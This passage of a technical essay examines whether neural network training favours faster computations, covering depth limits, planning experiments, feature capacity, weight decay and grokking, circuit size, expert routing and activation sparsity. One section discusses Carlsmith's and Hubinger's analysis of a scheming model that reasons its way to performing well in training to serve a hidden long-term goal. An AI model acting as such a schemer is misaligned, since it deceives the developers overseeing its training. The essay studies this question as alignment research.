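Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. If the conjecture is right, no fixed number of layers is enough for planning problems of every size.

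However, the theorem gives no minimum depth for a fixed input size. It describes how depth has to grow with n, so we can't use it to work out whether a problem with 50 states needs 6 layers or 600. It also concerns finding the exact best policy in the worst case, whereas a model may only need a good action in typical cases.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that fast parallel methods exist when each action has only one possible outcome. The doubling trick helps explain why. Combining the best single-step routes between every pair of states gives the best two-step routes, combining those gives the best four-step routes, and ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. When outcomes are random, we can't join routes in this way, because the best second action depends on where the first one led. The 64-outcome puzzle involves no chance, so it belongs to the easier kind.

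The theorem applies to any circuit that finds the best policy, whether the circuit compares candidates or applies rules, so it also doesn't favor heuristics over search. If the best policy needs a long chain, no set of rules can produce it in a short one. A shallow network could use heuristics or a smaller search, but either would give a worse policy and a higher loss than a full search.

Developers can raise the limit by adding layers, but they have done so slowly. According to Redwood Research, the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters, so a model with ten times the active parameters is about 1.8 times as deep. OpenAI doesn't publish its architectures, but its chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Models of this kind are therefore likely to remain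 unable to do long step-by-step searches in a single pass, even as they grow much wider.

### Does training shorten the chain?

The ordinary training loss has no term for serial depth, and the studies of which layers models use found no clear preference for short chains at equal loss. A more direct experiment would need a task that a network can solve only with a chain of known length.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, built a task from star-shaped graphs. Several branches of equal length lead away from a starting node, and the model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target. The branches all look alike near the start, so the model can't beat guessing unless it traces the path between the starting node and the target. Each model trained on branches of a single length and learned only from the correct final answer. Xu and colleagues counted a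 length as within a model's reach if the model did detectably better than chance.

A small eight-layer transformer managed three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, managed seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

The small transformer stopped far short of what its depth allows in theory. By Ma and Sojoudi's formula, which is based on an idealized construction, eight layers could look 33 links ahead. Adding layers didn't help either, so limited depth can't explain the failure.

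The model's failures look more like the effect of a speed prior. It first learned the heuristic of naming any neighbor of the starting node. On three-step problems, it usually went on to learn the full plan, but on longer ones it memorized the training graphs instead. Looking up a memorized answer and tracing a path can both fit the training data, but the lookup can take a much shorter chain of steps. Training therefore seems to have resulted in the shorter computation.

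But Xu and colleagues also found evidence that long plans are hard to discover in training, which is different from a bias toward short ones. Large models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps, yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. In earlier experiments that Xu and colleagues cite, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. If training were biased toward short chains themselves, adding short problems shouldn't help models learn long ones.

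A more likely explanation is that a model trained only on long problems gets no credit for a partial plan. If it traces seven steps of eight correctly, its answer may still be no better than a guess, so gradient descent does little to reinforce those seven steps. Training on short problems reinforces the first few steps, which the model can then repeat. This gives heuristics an advantage over searches that need a long chain of steps, but the advantage can disappear when the training data include easier cases.

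The small transformers that succeeded also don't seem to have used the shortest available chain. Their attention moved backwards along the path from the target, one node at a time, instead of spreading over all the branches in parallel. The parallel method would have saved very little on three-step problems, so this is only weak evidence against a pressure toward shorter chains. Problems with 15 steps would be a better test, because the parallel method could in principle finish in about four rounds by merging sets, while following the path would take 15.

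## Shared capacity and what a computation displaces

A search that follows a path one node at a time doesn't increase a network's operation count, but it uses layers, weights and part of the residual stream that the network could have used for something else. On this reading of speed, the penalty for a computation is whatever the network could have achieved instead with the same weights, dimensions and layers.

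Capacity is the limited room in weights and activations that all of a network's learned computations share. One computation displaces another only if that room is scarce. There is some sign that it is, because the small arithmetic models that Csordás and colleagues trained used more of their layers on the answer when they didn't also have to predict the question.

### How features share a dimension

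A network represents a feature of its input, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its activations. A vector of 8,192 numbers has room for only 8,192 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere because each one slightly activates the other. If both are rare, they seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

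Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, gave a formula for the fraction of a dimension that feature i gets:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

$W_i$ is the vector of weights that embeds feature i, and $W_i \cdot W_j$ measures how much features i and j overlap. The sum includes feature i itself, so $C_i$ is 1 if no other feature overlaps with feature i.

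Suppose two features share one dimension, each with a weight of 1. Then $C_1 = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2$, and the other feature also gets half. If the first feature's weight is 2, its share rises to 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and the other's falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The shares add up to one dimension in both cases. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so once the space is full, one feature's share can grow only if other shares shrink.

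They worked out the best allocation for a toy network that computes a weighted sum of its squared inputs. Suppose there are six features and three dimensions, and each feature is zero on 12 of every 13 inputs and has the same size whenever it appears. By their formulas, six equally important features get half a dimension each. A feature at least twice as important as each of the other five gets a whole dimension, and one at most a quarter as important gets none.

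At the best allocation, giving a little more room to any feature with a partial share would lower the loss at the same rate per dimension. A computation that takes up room therefore raises the loss on everything else by roughly that rate times the number of dimensions it takes up.

The weights determine how much room a computation takes, so displacement passes the variation test. It fails the pressure test as stated, because it does not make training favor either of two networks with equal total loss. It can still affect training by changing the total loss. Suppose two networks play chess equally well, one with a search that fills 300 dimensions and the other with rules that fill 500. The searching network has 200 more dimensions for everything else, so it should predict other text better, and training would tend to favor it because its total loss is lower.

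It can still affect which chess algorithm training produces, because algorithms that play chess equally well can differ in overall loss. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction about simplicity. Training might favor simplicity for its own sake, or it might favor simple algorithms because they free up parameters that can be used to get more reward elsewhere. He finds the second explanation more compelling.

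### What ten steps of reasoning displace

Carlsmith uses this idea to compare how much compute scheming and honesty need. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training will serve its long-term goal. If that takes at least ten steps, and the model finishes this reasoning before starting its task, the reasoning uses about 10/10,000, or 0.1 percent, of the compute that could have gone to the task.

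Carlsmith compares this with the parameters that a schemer might save by having a simpler goal. If at most 1 percent of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 of them, each takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001 percent of the model. This probably overstates the saving, since a schemer also needs a concept of honesty to understand what training rewards. If the two models differ only in which existing concept the goal points to, he estimates the difference at no more than about 50 parameters.

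The fraction of compute that the extra reasoning uses is therefore at least 1,000 times the fraction of parameters that the simpler goal saves. The comparison still needs an exchange rate, because one percent of compute and one percent of parameters may not be equally valuable. Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and invites people who know more about architectures to improve it.

The 0.1 percent figure also depends on fitting ten steps of reasoning into one layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so if each step takes a whole layer, ten steps take 12.5 percent of its depth. By the formula Liu and colleagues fitted, losing ten of the 80 layers would raise the part of the loss due to limited depth by about 14 percent.

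The 12.5 percent figure assumes that the layers doing this reasoning do nothing else. But a layer performs many computations in parallel, and Carlsmith grants that a model might do some of this reasoning alongside its work on the task. If the reasoning takes up 5 percent of each of ten layers, it displaces only about 0.6 percent of the network.

Hubinger suggested storing the conclusion in memory, which would avoid repeating the reasoning, but Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion also takes up room, much as a more complex goal would. Training might even fix the conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. The reasoning might also need its own parameters, which would make the schemer more complex as well as slower.

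His other caveat is slack, meaning how far a model can fall short of the best possible performance without training correcting it. A difference of 0.1 percent could easily be too small to matter next to larger influences, such as how much room developers give a model to write out its reasoning or how early they stop training. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than its simpler goal helps, but he thinks both effects could be negligible. Slack is a weaker objection if the true figure is nearer 12.5 percent, so the strength of the objection depends on how much reasoning fits into a layer and how much else the layer can do at the same time.

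### More room in larger networks

Hubinger thinks this pressure weakens as models grow, much like the commenter who expected speed to matter less in larger networks. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger takes the continued growth of models as evidence that training will favor simple algorithms more strongly.

The toy network of Scherlis and colleagues behaves this way. For the six equally important features, the minimum loss under their formula is 10.3 with three dimensions, 5.5 with four, 2.3 with five and zero with six. Adding the sixth dimension reduces the loss less than half as much as adding the fourth, and a seventh would not reduce it at all.

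A language model is unlikely to reach the point where it has spare capacity. In response to Hubinger's argument from double descent, Rohin Shah objected that current models don't fit all of their training data. Extra capacity can therefore still lower their loss, even if by less than in a smaller model.

A model's parameter count also grows faster than its depth, so scaling up reduces the share of capacity used by stored knowledge more than the share used by long chains of reasoning. Redwood Research estimates that a model with ten times the active parameters would have about 1.8 times the layers. A ten-layer chain of reasoning would then fall from 12.5 percent of the depth to about 7 percent, while a million-parameter concept would take up a tenth of its former share of the weights.

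### What weight decay charges for

Displacement matters through its effect on the loss for other predictions. Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which applies even when all the predictions are the same. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied what that penalty favors. They use "circuit" to mean any mechanism inside the network that maps inputs to output scores, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with small weights.

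They write the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2} \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction loss, ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of the weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Once a network answers every training question correctly, it can still lower the first term by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Suppose two circuits produce the same scores, but one has a norm of 20 and the other has a norm of 30. Their penalties are 200α and 450α, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening the first circuit and weakening the second.

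Varma and colleagues used this to explain grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then learns to generalize. In their account, the network learns the memorizing circuit first because it is quicker to learn, but the generalizing circuit is more efficient, so training eventually shifts the network toward it.

The memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while the generalizing circuit already handles it. The theory therefore predicts that memorizing is more efficient than generalizing below some critical number of examples.

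The main experiments used one-layer transformers that added two numbers modulo 113, so the total wraps around to zero when it reaches 113. There are 12,769 possible questions. To isolate memorization, the researchers trained networks on random answers, which leave nothing to generalize. These networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score as the number of examples grew, while the norm needed by networks that relied on the generalizing circuit stayed the same.

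The researchers then took networks that already generalized and trained them further on part of the same data. When the number of examples was below a sharp threshold, the networks went back to memorizing, and accuracy on other questions fell almost to zero. The threshold didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. They also ran 200 training runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, a range in which they expected the two circuits to be closely matched, and at least six ended with partial generalization.

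This is much better evidence for the pressure test than any result about depth, because the competing circuits both answer the training questions correctly. But the results varied a lot between runs, and some memorizing circuits were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues for a stronger claim, that after memorization the network moves among the settings with zero loss in whichever direction reduces the norm fastest. In its simplest case, a model with three weights is trained to add three numbers from one example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The weights (2, 1, 0) fit this example but give 4 for 1 + 2 + 3, and their squares add up to 5. The weights (1, 1, 1) also fit, their squares add up to only 3, and they add any three numbers correctly. From every starting point the researchers tried, training first found a setting that fit the example and then moved straight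 to (1, 1, 1).

The effect shouldn't depend much on the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves, under standard assumptions about the gradients, that four optimizers (SGD, AdamW, Muon and Lion) all obey

$$\lVert W_{t+1} \rVert^2 \le (1 - \lambda) \lVert W_t \rVert^2 + \rho_t$$

Each update shrinks the squared norm of a weight matrix W by a fraction λ, and the gradient adds back at most $\rho_t$, which has a fixed upper limit. If λ is 0.01 and the gradient never adds more than 5 per update, the squared norm settles at or below 500. This bound only limits the size of the weights. Showing that training moves toward the smallest norm requires a further argument, like the one in *The Geometry of Grokking*.

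*When Data Falls Short* (2025) disputes that the norm matters at all. Its networks learned to generalize on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm kept rising, which shows that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that grokking can happen without weight decay, and guessed that gradient descent has some other effect in the same direction as weight decay. But a rising norm doesn't show that the generalizing circuit is inefficient, because efficiency depends on the norm for a given score, and without weight decay nothing opposes the growth of the scores.

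Weight decay can work against a speed prior. Looking up a stored answer is about as fast as a computation can be, but weight decay removes the lookup once there are enough examples, because every stored answer takes more weight. Varma and colleagues also caution that their theory covers only the norm of the weights, and that a realistic network has other constraints, such as limited room in its activations, and has many circuits that each contribute part of the answer.

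### From weight norm to circuit size

Weight norm would track a form of running time if it tracked the size of a Boolean circuit, because each gate in a circuit runs once. Jacot (2025) argues in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that training a residual network comes close to finding the smallest circuit that fits the data. No known method for finding that circuit directly is much faster than trying every circuit. Jacot's networks, unlike transformers, have no attention.

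Jacot's argument links circuit size to a measure of the weights. A simplified version of his measure is

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \, \lVert \partial f_\theta / \partial \theta_i \rVert$$

It adds up the sizes of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly the network's output $f_\theta$ responds to that weight. If the total $R$ is small, we can delete most of the connections at random and rescale the rest without changing the output much. Keeping the error around $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ connections. With $R = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a million connections, even if the original network had a trillion. A network with few connections corresponds to a small circuit.

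Jacot also proves a bound in the other direction by building a residual network with a small R from any small circuit. (Both proofs use a more complicated version of R.) Together, the bounds imply that minimizing R gives a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest circuit's size.

This guarantee is loose. In an earlier example, a set of chess rules took 5,000 gates and an equally good search took 16,000. Even if the rules were the smallest possible circuit, the guarantee would allow up to about 25 million gates, so it couldn't exclude the search.

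The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- The task is hard to approximate, so that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot thinks language qualifies easily. He estimates from published scaling results that gates grow as about the 18th power of accuracy, in which case halving the error takes about 260,000 times as many.
- The function has no sudden jumps, so a small change in the input can't cause an arbitrarily large change in the output.
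- The network can be as wide and as deep as necessary.

Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which differs from R. The theorem also concerns the network with the smallest R, and gradient descent may end at a different one. Jacot describes his result as a first step and leaves it to later work to show that gradient descent reaches that network. So although circuit size passes the variation test, the claim that training favors smaller circuits is a conjecture.

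One detail looks like a true speed prior. Jacot's construction measures a circuit with $n_\ell$ gates in layer ℓ by

$$|C|_{2/3} = \Big( \sum_\ell n_\ell^{2/3} \Big)^{3/2}$$

A circuit of 900 gates has a size of 900 by this measure if the gates are in a single layer, and 2,700 if they are in nine layers of 100. The measure increasingly penalizes depth, which a ceiling on the number of layers can't do. But this penalty appears in only one of the two bounds, and Jacot thinks it's probably an artifact of the proof or of how he defined R.

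Circuit size counts total work. A loop of ten gates that runs 1,000 times is a short program, but a circuit has no loops, so it needs 10,000 gates. Jacot notes that the smallest circuit predicts worse than the shortest program roughly when the program's running time is much longer than its description. Circuit size doesn't measure waiting time, since many gates can run in parallel.

For networks that loop, time drops out again. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply one block of weights repeatedly, add to their memory at each round and decide for themselves when to stop. If K(f) is the length of the shortest program for a function f, and the weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, then for complex functions

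$$\min_\theta \frac{\lVert \theta \rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \approx \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

The left side is the smallest sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a power p, measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight. For a program of $2^{20}$ bits, the right side is about 52,000. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the formula does not account for the program's running time.

The two results differ because a looped network can reuse its weights, while Jacot's network needs new weights for every step. An ordinary transformer falls between them. It applies the same weights at every token position, so if 16 candidate moves are at 16 positions, one set of weights can score them all. That set contributes once to the weight norm but 16 times to the circuit size. If all 16 moves are at one position, a single layer needs 16 copies of the weights. Every forward pass reuses all of the network's weights,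 and Musat lists chain of thought among the forms of looping that let a transformer run any program.

Like Jacot's, this theorem describes the best possible weights and doesn't establish whether training finds them. It does show that weight decay can't be a speed prior in general. Whether a network with a small weight norm also does little computation depends on how much the architecture lets it reuse its weights.

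### Does a search take more room?

A search has an advantage in weights over a stock of rules when the task is varied enough, because the stock grows with the number of situations and a search procedure need not. Hubinger gave the same reason about gates. The point at which weight decay began to favor the search would correspond to the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues found. The parallel is imperfect, since a good rule also works on new cases, and a few rules may cover most of a task.

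Heuristics may need less room in activations than search does. Most rules don't apply at any given position, so they can share dimensions in superposition, as other rare features do. The candidates in a parallel search are all present at once, so they would interfere if they overlapped. Suppose each of the puzzle's 64 final positions takes 20 dimensions. The search then needs 1,280 dimensions, about 16 percent of a residual stream 8,192 wide, while it scores them. A network with plenty of weights and little room in its activations would do better to store rules than to search.

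Carlsmith offers another reason to expect heuristics to use capacity well. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one out of love for it and the other for money to spend on something else. He would bet on the first to do better, whose mind might consist largely of tastes and rules of thumb about bricks. He considers the argument speculative. It also bears only loosely on search, because it compares direct with instrumental motives.

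The discrimination test therefore has no general answer for capacity. On varied tasks, weight norm can favor search while room in the activations can favor heuristics. If researchers had a searching network and a rule-based network that performed equally well, they could compare search and heuristics directly by pruning each network down to the parts that a given behavior needs.

Training might also reach the rules first even if the search is smaller. Jacot expects that when the best circuit is a sum of separate circuits, a network can learn them one at a time, and that the difficulty then grows exponentially with the size of the largest one rather than the size of the sum. A hundred rules of ten gates each make a circuit of 1,000 gates, but the network never has to find more than ten gates at once. A search with 200 gates is a fifth of the size, but if no part of it is useful alone, the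 network has to find all 200 together. Training would then favor heuristics because they are easier to find, even where search would take less compute to run. The star-shaped graphs are an example, since models there got no credit for a partial plan.

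## Expert routing and activation sparsity

The discussion so far has assumed that a network carries out all of its arithmetic on every input, but some modern networks can skip part of it. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its experts for each token, and in some models most units inside an MLP output exactly zero, so later steps can skip them. If the weights determined how much arithmetic a network skips, a speed prior could apply to its actual operations as well as to the algorithm it implements.

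### From router scores to a weighted sum

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual MLP with N parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router. The router is typically a single matrix. Multiplying the token's vector h by this matrix gives a score $s_i$ for each expert, which the layer turns into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities. If T is that set and $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert i, a common version of the layer's output is

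$$y = \sum_{i \in T} \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j} \, E_i(h)$$

Suppose four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The layer runs only the first two experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.625 and 0.375, and adds the results.

Without some correction, training can end up sending most tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens improves faster, which raises its scores and brings it still more tokens. Developers often counter this with a load-balancing loss:

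$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of routing choices in a batch that go to expert i, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and even routing, the loss is α. If one expert gets 70 percent of the tokens and the others get 10 percent each, and the average probabilities match these shares, the loss is 2.08α. The shares $f_i$ come from all-or-nothing choices, so gradient descent can't adjust them directly and instead lowers the loss by moving probability away from busy experts.

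A strong balancing loss can interfere with prediction, so DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, mainly balances load by adding a bias to each expert's score. The bias affects which experts are in the top k, but not their weights in the weighted sum. After each training step, the training program slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. If two experts have scores of 0.30 and 0.28, a bias of −0.03 on the first is enough to send the token to the second.

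### Which experts run, but not how many

Mistral AI's model page, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion, or about 5 percent, are active, meaning they are used to process a given token. The previous version activated 41 billion of 675 billion, or 6 percent, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). At two operations per active parameter, Mistral Large 4 does about 104 billion operations per token, excluding attention. Llama 3.1 70B does 140 billion, although it has only a fifteenth as many total parameters.

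In standard top-k routing, the developer sets how many experts run for each token, and the router selects which ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, each token uses 8 of 128 experts per layer. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128, and when the experts are the same size, every choice takes the same number of operations. That number therefore doesn't depend on whether the router has been trained or how hard the token is. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) considers this kind of constraint a drawback that can reduce a model's flexibility and performance.

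The operation count therefore fails the variation test for these models too. Even if one group of experts carried out a search and another applied rules, both would use the same number of operations, so the router couldn't reduce the count by choosing between them. Sending hard inputs to different experts than easy ones wouldn't change the count either. The count can vary in some newer designs, which include experts that do nothing or let tokens skip layers.

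Routing can affect waiting time, however. Suppose four experts run on four chips, and each of 1,000 tokens goes to one expert. With even routing, every chip handles 250 tokens. If one expert gets 700, its chip takes 2.8 times as long and the others have to wait, although the total arithmetic is the same. The load-balancing loss penalizes this imbalance, so it pushes training to reduce a form of running time. But this doesn't support the case for heuristics, because a search doesn't inherently spread a batch of tokens less evenly over the experts.

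### When a zero saves work

An ordinary MLP with $d_{\text{ff}}$ internal units computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{ff}}} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

The vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate unit i, σ is a nonlinear activation function, and $v_i$ is what the unit adds to the output. If σ is ReLU, every unit with a negative input outputs zero. Activation sparsity is the share of units that output zero on a given input.

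When $a_i$ is zero, a program can skip the multiplication by $v_i$. Li, You and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that if $s$ units are nonzero and the residual stream has width $d_{\text{model}}$, multiplying by the second matrix takes $2 d_{\text{model}} s$ operations instead of $2 d_{\text{model}} d_{\text{ff}}$. T5-Base, an older Google language model, has a width of 768 and 3,072 units per MLP. With 83 nonzero units, or 2.7 percent, this multiplication takes about 130,000 operations instead of 4.7 million.

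The first matrix still takes 4.7 million operations, because the program has to compute $k_i \cdot x$ to find out which units are zero. Having 97 percent zeros therefore saves just under half of the MLP's arithmetic. To save more, the program has to predict which units will be active before computing them, for example with a small extra network.

Most current language models don't produce exact zeros at all. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used gated design is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models:

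$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big( xW_{\text{up}} \odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \big) W_{\text{down}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers. A program can treat the values closest to zero as zero, but this changes the output slightly.

Hardware limits the savings further. GPUs and TPUs, the chips that run most large models, are built to multiply whole blocks of numbers, including zeros. Li and colleagues wrote code that skipped the zeros when multiplying by the second matrix, but this cut the time per token by only about 10 percent in T5-11B, even with at most 128 active units per MLP. They attributed the small gain to poor hardware support for zeros whose positions change with each input.

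Processing many tokens together makes the problem worse. If each unit has an independent 3 percent chance of being active on each token, a batch of 100 tokens leaves only about 5 percent of the units unused, so the chip has to load nearly all the weights.

Sparsity can still save time in favorable conditions. Luo and colleagues trained a 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model that generated text 4.1 times as fast with software that exploits sparsity as with software that doesn't. For models without exact zeros, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical speedup at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times.

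Even where skipping inactive units saves time, the training loss doesn't reward the saving. A speed prior based on sparsity would need some other pressure to reduce the number of active units.

### Lazy neurons

Li and colleagues found that ordinary training greatly reduces the number of active units. In T5-Base, about half the units are nonzero before training, as expected with random weights. After training, an average of 2.7 percent are nonzero, ranging from 1.1 percent in the sparsest layer to 12.0 percent in the densest. The number of active units therefore passes the variation test, because it changes with the weights even when the architecture is fixed.

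The researchers recorded the activity of every unit in one layer on about 410,000 tokens. All of the units were active at least occasionally, but about 93.5 percent were active less than a tenth of the time. Different inputs use different units, so permanently dead units don't explain the result.

Wider versions of T5 had a smaller percentage of active units but a larger number of them. They therefore did more nonzero work per token, even though the percentage makes them look more efficient.

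To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained image-recognition transformers on increasingly meaningless data. With random labels, or with images made of random pixels, fewer than 10 percent of the units in every layer were active after training. They also trained on an endless supply of new random images with random labels, which no network could fit. Some middle layers then had 10 to 20 percent of their units active, still far below the 50 percent active before training. The sparsity therefore doesn't depend on finding an efficient solution to a task.

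### Why training turns units off

Li and colleagues traced the effect to the first gradient. Take a network whose last layer computes $f = \sum_j a_j v_j$ and whose loss is half the squared distance between f and a target y. The derivative of the loss with respect to an active unit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i} = a_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \, v_i \cdot v_j - v_i \cdot y$$

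At the start of training, the vectors $v_i$ are random and independent of the target, so the last two terms average to zero. The first term is positive, so gradient descent tends to lower the activations of active units. An active unit with random output weights adds noise to the answer, and reducing that noise reduces the error. This happens whatever the target is, which fits the results with random labels. A similar result holds for the loss that language models use, but neither proof covers later training, when the weights depend on the data.

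In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to earlier layers and tracked how the weights change. ReLU outputs are never negative, so reducing the inputs to the next layer's units means lowering that layer's weights, which pushes more units below zero. The researchers observed this downward drift in the weights even when they trained on pure noise. It was strongest in the first steps and depended on the optimizer. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, sped it up. One exception was an image network that subtracts the average from each unit's input, which disrupts the drift.

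This looks like a by-product of the loss and the optimizer rather than a pressure to compute less. It also can't be a choice between a search and a set of rules, because most of the drift happens in the first training steps, before the network has learned either.

The drift may even go further than is good for predictions. GPT-nano, a small language model, reached nearly 90 percent zeros without any intervention. When Shvetsov and colleagues varied the sparsity of several small networks directly, performance stayed almost flat up to about 70 percent and then fell sharply. They fitted this curve, where s is the share of zeros and 1 is the best performance for each architecture:

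$$\text{performance} = 0.978 - 0.635 \, s^{16.72}$$

The loss of performance is negligible at s = 0.7 but about 0.11 at s = 0.9. However, the curve combines results from very different networks, and the 70 percent threshold isn't general. Li and colleagues found that T5 performed almost as well when they kept only the 64 largest activations in each MLP, about 2 percent of the units in T5-Base.

### Flat minima and equal loss

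Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, offer an explanation that also covers later training. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Gradient descent on random batches of data is noisy, and the noise tends to push a network out of sharp minima and into flat ones. For ReLU networks, the researchers derived a relationship of the form

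$$\text{share of active units} = \frac{\text{sharpness}}{\lVert \text{MLP inputs} \rVert^2 \times |\text{gradients}|^2}$$

"Sharpness" here is a weighted sum of several measures that are lower at flatter minima. A ReLU unit whose input is well below zero still outputs zero when its weights change slightly, so inactive units could make a minimum flatter.

This could favor sparsity even at equal loss, because two settings with the same loss can differ in flatness. But Peng and colleagues report that the ratio fell during training because the denominator grew faster than the sharpness term, so a trend toward flatter minima may not explain much of the sparsity. Their architectural changes to encourage sparsity increased it by at least 36 percent relative to standard transformers. This shows that the factors in the equation can be manipulated, but the changes affected the input size and activation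 function as well as flatness.

The pressure test asks only whether training tends to reach the cheaper solution, so a by-product could still pass it. Luo and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence. They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with either ReLU or SiLU and measured how many units they could drop before perplexity rose by 1 percent. The share of units that remained, A, changed with the amount of training data, D, as follows:

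$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(D) = A_0 + e^{\,b - cD^{\alpha}} \qquad A_{\text{SiLU}}(D) = A_0 - \frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}$$

The constants that determine the trend are positive, and their values differ between models. With more data, ReLU models used fewer units and SiLU models used more, although both performed about equally well. The share of active units took much longer to settle than the loss did, so training kept reducing the number of active units in ReLU models while the loss barely changed. This comes close to passing the pressure test.

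The opposite trend in SiLU models suggests that this isn't a general preference for less computation. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) had already compared ReLU, GELU and SiLU in the same 1.3-billion-parameter design, trained on 100 billion tokens. The models performed similarly, but the ReLU version was much sparser. A pressure that depends on ReLU can't explain why a SwiGLU model would favor heuristics.

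### Newer models and larger ones

Some recent models use squared ReLU, which has the same zeros as ReLU but squares the positive values. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of zeros in a 162-million-parameter model rose from about 50 to 82 percent during training. In Nemotron-H-8B, which combines attention with other kinds of layers, the share of zeros averaged 92.7 percent. So the sparsity that Li and colleagues described persists in newer architectures that can produce exact zeros.

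Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many activations they could set to zero in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In each vector, they kept just enough of the largest entries to make up a chosen fraction of its total absolute size, and set the rest to zero. If the entries are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 and the fraction is 0.85, the first three remain and the sparsity is 40 percent. The researchers define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps 99 percent of its accuracy.

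Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size, which suggests that larger models contain more computation they don't need. Ordinary training leaves this computation in place, and the model performs it on every token, whereas a strong pressure against unnecessary work should have removed it.

Luo and colleagues found that model size had little effect on the share of active units when the ratio of width to depth stayed similar. Between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, the limiting share rose by 1.7 percentage points in ReLU models and fell by 2.7 points in SiLU models. Their 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model was approaching a limit of 6.5 percent. If the share stays roughly constant, the number of active units grows with the model. Larger models also predict better, so the models aren't compared at equal loss, but there's no sign that larger models use their extra parameters to make do with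 fewer active units.

### Do hard inputs activate more units?

If the number of active units measured the work a problem requires, harder inputs should activate more of them. Szatkowski and colleagues found that models often tolerated having more activations set to zero on tasks where they were more accurate, but the pattern was inconsistent. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, trained to write out its thinking, tolerated slightly more zeros than the standard version on grade-school math. It tolerated fewer on a test of general knowledge, partly because high sparsity made its answers exceed the researchers' length limit.

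In Nemotron-H-8B, the lowest average sparsity among 256 batches was within one percentage point of the overall mean, so the sparsest and densest batches must be similar on average. Easy and hard tokens could still differ in sparsity, because averaging over many tokens could hide the difference.

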